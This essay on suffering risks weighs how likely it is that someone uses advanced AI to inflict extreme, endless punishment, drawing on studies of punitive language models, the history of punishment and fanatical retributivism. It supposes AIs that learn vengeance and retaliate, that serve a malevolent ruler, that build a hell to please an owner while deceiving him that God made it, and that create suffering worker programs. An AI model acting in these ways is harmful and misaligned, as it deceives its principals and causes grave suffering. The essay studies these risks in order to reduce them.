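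Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A ruler who condemned one in a quadrillion of them would have ten billion victims, more than the number of people alive today.

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could suffer. If it could not, greater power would loosen the limits on punishment much less. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a future society might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, but living bodies would still need food, space and care. At $93 a day, an older American figure for prison segregation, isolating one prisoner for 40 years would cost about $1.4 million, and isolating a million would cost about $1.4 trillion.

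Mercy and proportionality limit what a punisher wants to do, so they would still restrain a ruler who was no longer limited by death, expense or reluctant helpers. The judge who wanted the smuggler to serve his last three months would presumably want the same three months if she had a superintelligent AI at her command. But the gaoler who wanted the man to shiver, and would gladly have added another year, would become more dangerous with one.

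### Would machines be reluctant?

Cruel governments have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people were reluctant. Sanson asked for permission to shorten Damiens's agony, and the executioner at Bamberg begged Junius to invent a confession. An AI official could be more reluctant than a human one or much less so, depending on what its developers train it to refuse and whether its owner can undo that training.

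Researchers have begun to study how punitive language models are, mostly in response to minor wrongs. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, described 450 everyday wrongs, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, to 871 people. They asked how relatives and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would react, and how they should. People predicted that 60 percent of strangers, 38 percent of acquaintances and 22 percent of relatives and close friends would do nothing. Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint. But predicting more gossip than people do is very different from wanting someone to suffer.

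*Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with four language models in a game where players could pay to punish an unfair division. It concluded that the models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforced fairness. This is unsurprising, since language models have no use for money. The four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two from DeepSeek, are also now old.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering models towards anger tended to make them recommend harsher punishments, as anger does in people, when the models reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models.

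*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This suggests that models can reproduce the sentences judges typically give, but it does not show that those sentences are fair. A model that had learned from harsher judges would presumably be harsher.

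An AI might also want revenge itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* suggests that a model could pick up vengeful habits from human writing, and gives Bing's chatbot as an example. Training might also favour AIs that retaliate, much as evolution may have favoured angry people because others learned not to cheat them. Such an AI could keep punishing long after deterrence had stopped mattering.

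None of these experiments tested whether a model would help to inflict extreme suffering. Even an AI with no punitive leanings could do so if it obeyed a punitive owner. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that making AI follow human intentions is enough to prevent s-risks, since such an AI would also reliably serve a malevolent ruler.

### Fanatical retributivism

The researchers who ran the six-country survey of attitudes to hell think the greatest danger comes from fanatical retributivism, the wish to inflict extreme or endless punishment on a broad class of people seen as evil. They argue that most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. A fanatic may drop both limits because he thinks everyone who rejects his ideology is guilty and can never be redeemed.

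According to some religious texts, most people are condemned to punishment. Augustine thought that God left many more people under punishment than he rescued. Two sayings attributed to Muhammad in *Sahih al-Bukhari*, one of the most authoritative Sunni collections, put the share of people destined for hell at 99 of every 100 and 999 of every 1,000. Most believers don't take such numbers as a guide to what humans should do, but someone who did would conclude that a very large number of people should be punished.

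The researchers cite the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng as places where the suffering seemed to exceed any practical purpose. But excess alone is weak evidence of retribution. Guards at Tuol Sleng, like the Bamberg court, tortured people to get confessions and the names of accomplices. They then had nearly all the prisoners killed. A regime that wanted its enemies to suffer for as long as possible would have kept them alive.

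The researchers also worry about purity spirals, in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment by being more extreme. They give the French Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution as examples. In such a movement, anyone who proposed merely executing an enemy might look like a sympathiser, much as Germans who urged caution in witch trials were accused of protecting witches. The movement might also keep redefining evil so that it never ran out of people to punish.

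Distance makes punishment easier to inflict. With a powerful enough AI, someone who wanted a hell could order its creation as quickly and abstractly as they might answer a survey, and would never have to watch anyone suffer in it.

### How someone might come to build a hell

A believer could decide that God wants him to build the hell that scripture describes. Other believers have acted to make prophecies come true. The Islamic State fought for Dabiq, a small town in Syria, largely because of a saying that an apocalyptic battle would take place there. But it gave the town up in October 2016 with little resistance, so even fanatics sometimes put off fulfilling a prophecy when the odds are bad. A ruler with a superintelligent AI would not have to wait for better odds.

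This could also happen without an order. The researchers imagine an AI so eager to please that it reshapes the world to match its owner's beliefs. If he expects to wake up in paradise and see the damned from there, as Aquinas taught, the AI might build a paradise and a hell, and let him think God had made them.

But an AI that only wanted to please its owner could fill hell with puppets that feel nothing. The owner would see what he expected, like the crowds who did not know that the executioner had already strangled the prisoner. The AI would need real victims only if it was trying to make the scripture true, or if the owner insisted on real pain and could check. An AI that never deceived anyone couldn't use puppets, but it also couldn't pass off its own work as God's.

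Secular movements could take a more direct route, punishing "traitors" or "counter-revolutionaries" instead of sinners. Even people who reject retribution on principle can wish for extreme retribution. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies that people have free will, opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy in which Hitler is paralysed, blinded and kept alive in agony. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it. His example is good evidence that the impulse can arise without religion and that people can have it without endorsing it.

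### Punishers, sadists and the indifferent

Much future suffering might involve no wish to punish. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk call an s-risk "incidental" if the suffering is a side effect of some other goal and "agential" if someone causes it intentionally. In one of Sotala and Gloor's examples of incidental suffering, an AI builds worker programs that feel pain, because pain steers behaviour efficiently. In another, an AI runs detailed simulations of people to study them, then deletes them.

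Indifferent, sadistic and punitive agents would stop causing suffering for different reasons. An indifferent factory owner would switch to workers that feel nothing if they cost less. A sadist would reject a victim that feels nothing, but he might accept a different victim. A retributivist would accept neither substitute, but she would release the prisoner if she learned he was innocent or had served what he deserved. A fanatical retributivist is harder to stop, because he thinks the punishment can never be enough and may treat evidence of innocence as a trick.

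Some writers on s-risks define sadism more broadly, as any wish for more suffering for its own sake, including the wish that people should suffer because they deserve it, so that someone could be a sadist without enjoying anyone's pain. This definition is reasonable in that the victim suffers just as much either way. But it obscures the fact that an argument about guilt or proportion might change a retributivist's mind and would not persuade someone who simply enjoys others' pain.

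Powerful agents seem more likely to cause suffering incidentally than as punishment, because incidental suffering requires only that they don't care. Sotala and Gloor quote the argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, mostly because factory farming is cheap, and they might stop if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Lazy people are also easier to bargain with. Someone who wanted to end factory farming could pay farmers to stop, but a fanatic would see an offer to buy his prisoners' freedom as a bribe.

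### Reasons for doubt

The most obvious objection is that in Christianity and Islam only God may condemn people to hell. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would consider it blasphemous. This is probably a real protection, but courts that left the final judgment to God still burned heretics. Some courts also tried to influence God's verdict. Until the end of the fourteenth century, French courts refused to let condemned prisoners confess to a priest, against the Church's wishes. The historian Johan Huizinga thought the purpose was to add the certainty of hell to the pain of death.

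That custom also qualifies a second objection, that no state has tried to make punishment endless. If Huizinga was right, French courts tried to do so by the only means they believed they had. Apart from this case, the objection is fairly strong. States could have tormented their worst enemies for years instead of hours, and usually did not. The judges who condemned Damiens planned a single afternoon of torture, and other judges secretly had prisoners strangled. Lack of means can't explain why they stopped so early.

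Open societies have also become much milder. If this trend continues, the people who control advanced AI may have less interest in cruelty than any earlier rulers. But the trend has exceptions, such as the growing number of Americans serving life without parole. It may also depend partly on whether people can see the suffering. If they have come to dislike the sight of pain more than its infliction, as Gatrell suspected of the Victorians, a hell hidden in a computer might not trouble them much.

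Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people would do, and punitive people may never gain control of anything. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that sadism tends to occur with manipulativeness and narcissism, which may help people gain power. This applies better to sadists than to sincere retributivists, who have no obvious advantage in seizing power, although fanatical movements have taken over several countries.

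The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents would rather use their resources for something else.

### A rough estimate

In this argument, several things must go wrong before someone builds a hell, so the probability of that outcome is the product of their probabilities. The figures in this table are illustrative guesses, and each assumes that the events in the rows above it have already happened.

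| Step | Low | Middle | High | What the historical record can tell us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person or small group gains unchecked power over advanced AI | 1% | 10% | 30% | Very little, since every past ruler needed human helpers |
| They want extreme, endless punishment for others | 2% | 10% | 25% | Something, from surveys and the history of hell, but mostly about ordinary people |
| They would actually carry it out | 1% | 10% | 50% | A little, from tyrants, who mostly killed their enemies |
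| Nobody stops them or changes their minds | 10% | 50% | 90% | Very little, since past regimes fell to rivals, armies or old age |
| **All four** | **1 in 5 million** | **1 in 2,000** | **1 in 30** | |

For example, the middle estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The high estimate is about 170,000 times the low one, so the calculation is more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies than for making predictions. Surveys are most informative about the second step, but rulers are not a random sample of the population. If fanatics are more likely than others to seize power, that step's probability should be higher. The first and last steps matter just as much, but history provides the least evidence about them because they concern limits that technology might remove.

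A researcher who ran an early pilot of the hell question guessed that there may be more than a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. His guess is within the range in the table, but it covers more than retribution, since such a regime might cause suffering for other reasons.

The table also assumes that only one person or group gains power. Suppose instead that twenty rulers share it, and that each has a 1 percent chance of both wanting a hell and being willing to build it, as in the middle column. If their characters are independent, the chance that at least one of them would try is

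1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Dividing power among twenty people, rather than giving it all to one, makes it more likely that somebody will try to build a hell, but the other nineteen might stop them. Nobody could stop a single ruler who tried.

People who study s-risks take even small probabilities seriously because there could be so many victims. If a hell held ten billion minds, the low estimate would imply that an expected 2,000 of them would be tormented without end. This figure should not persuade a sceptic by itself, because multiplying a tiny guess by an enormous number can easily give an alarming result. But whatever the true numbers are, halving the probability of any step would halve the expected number of victims. Preventing anyone from gaining unchecked power would also protect people from sadists and the indifferent, and it would not require anybody to change their mind about what the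 wicked deserve.
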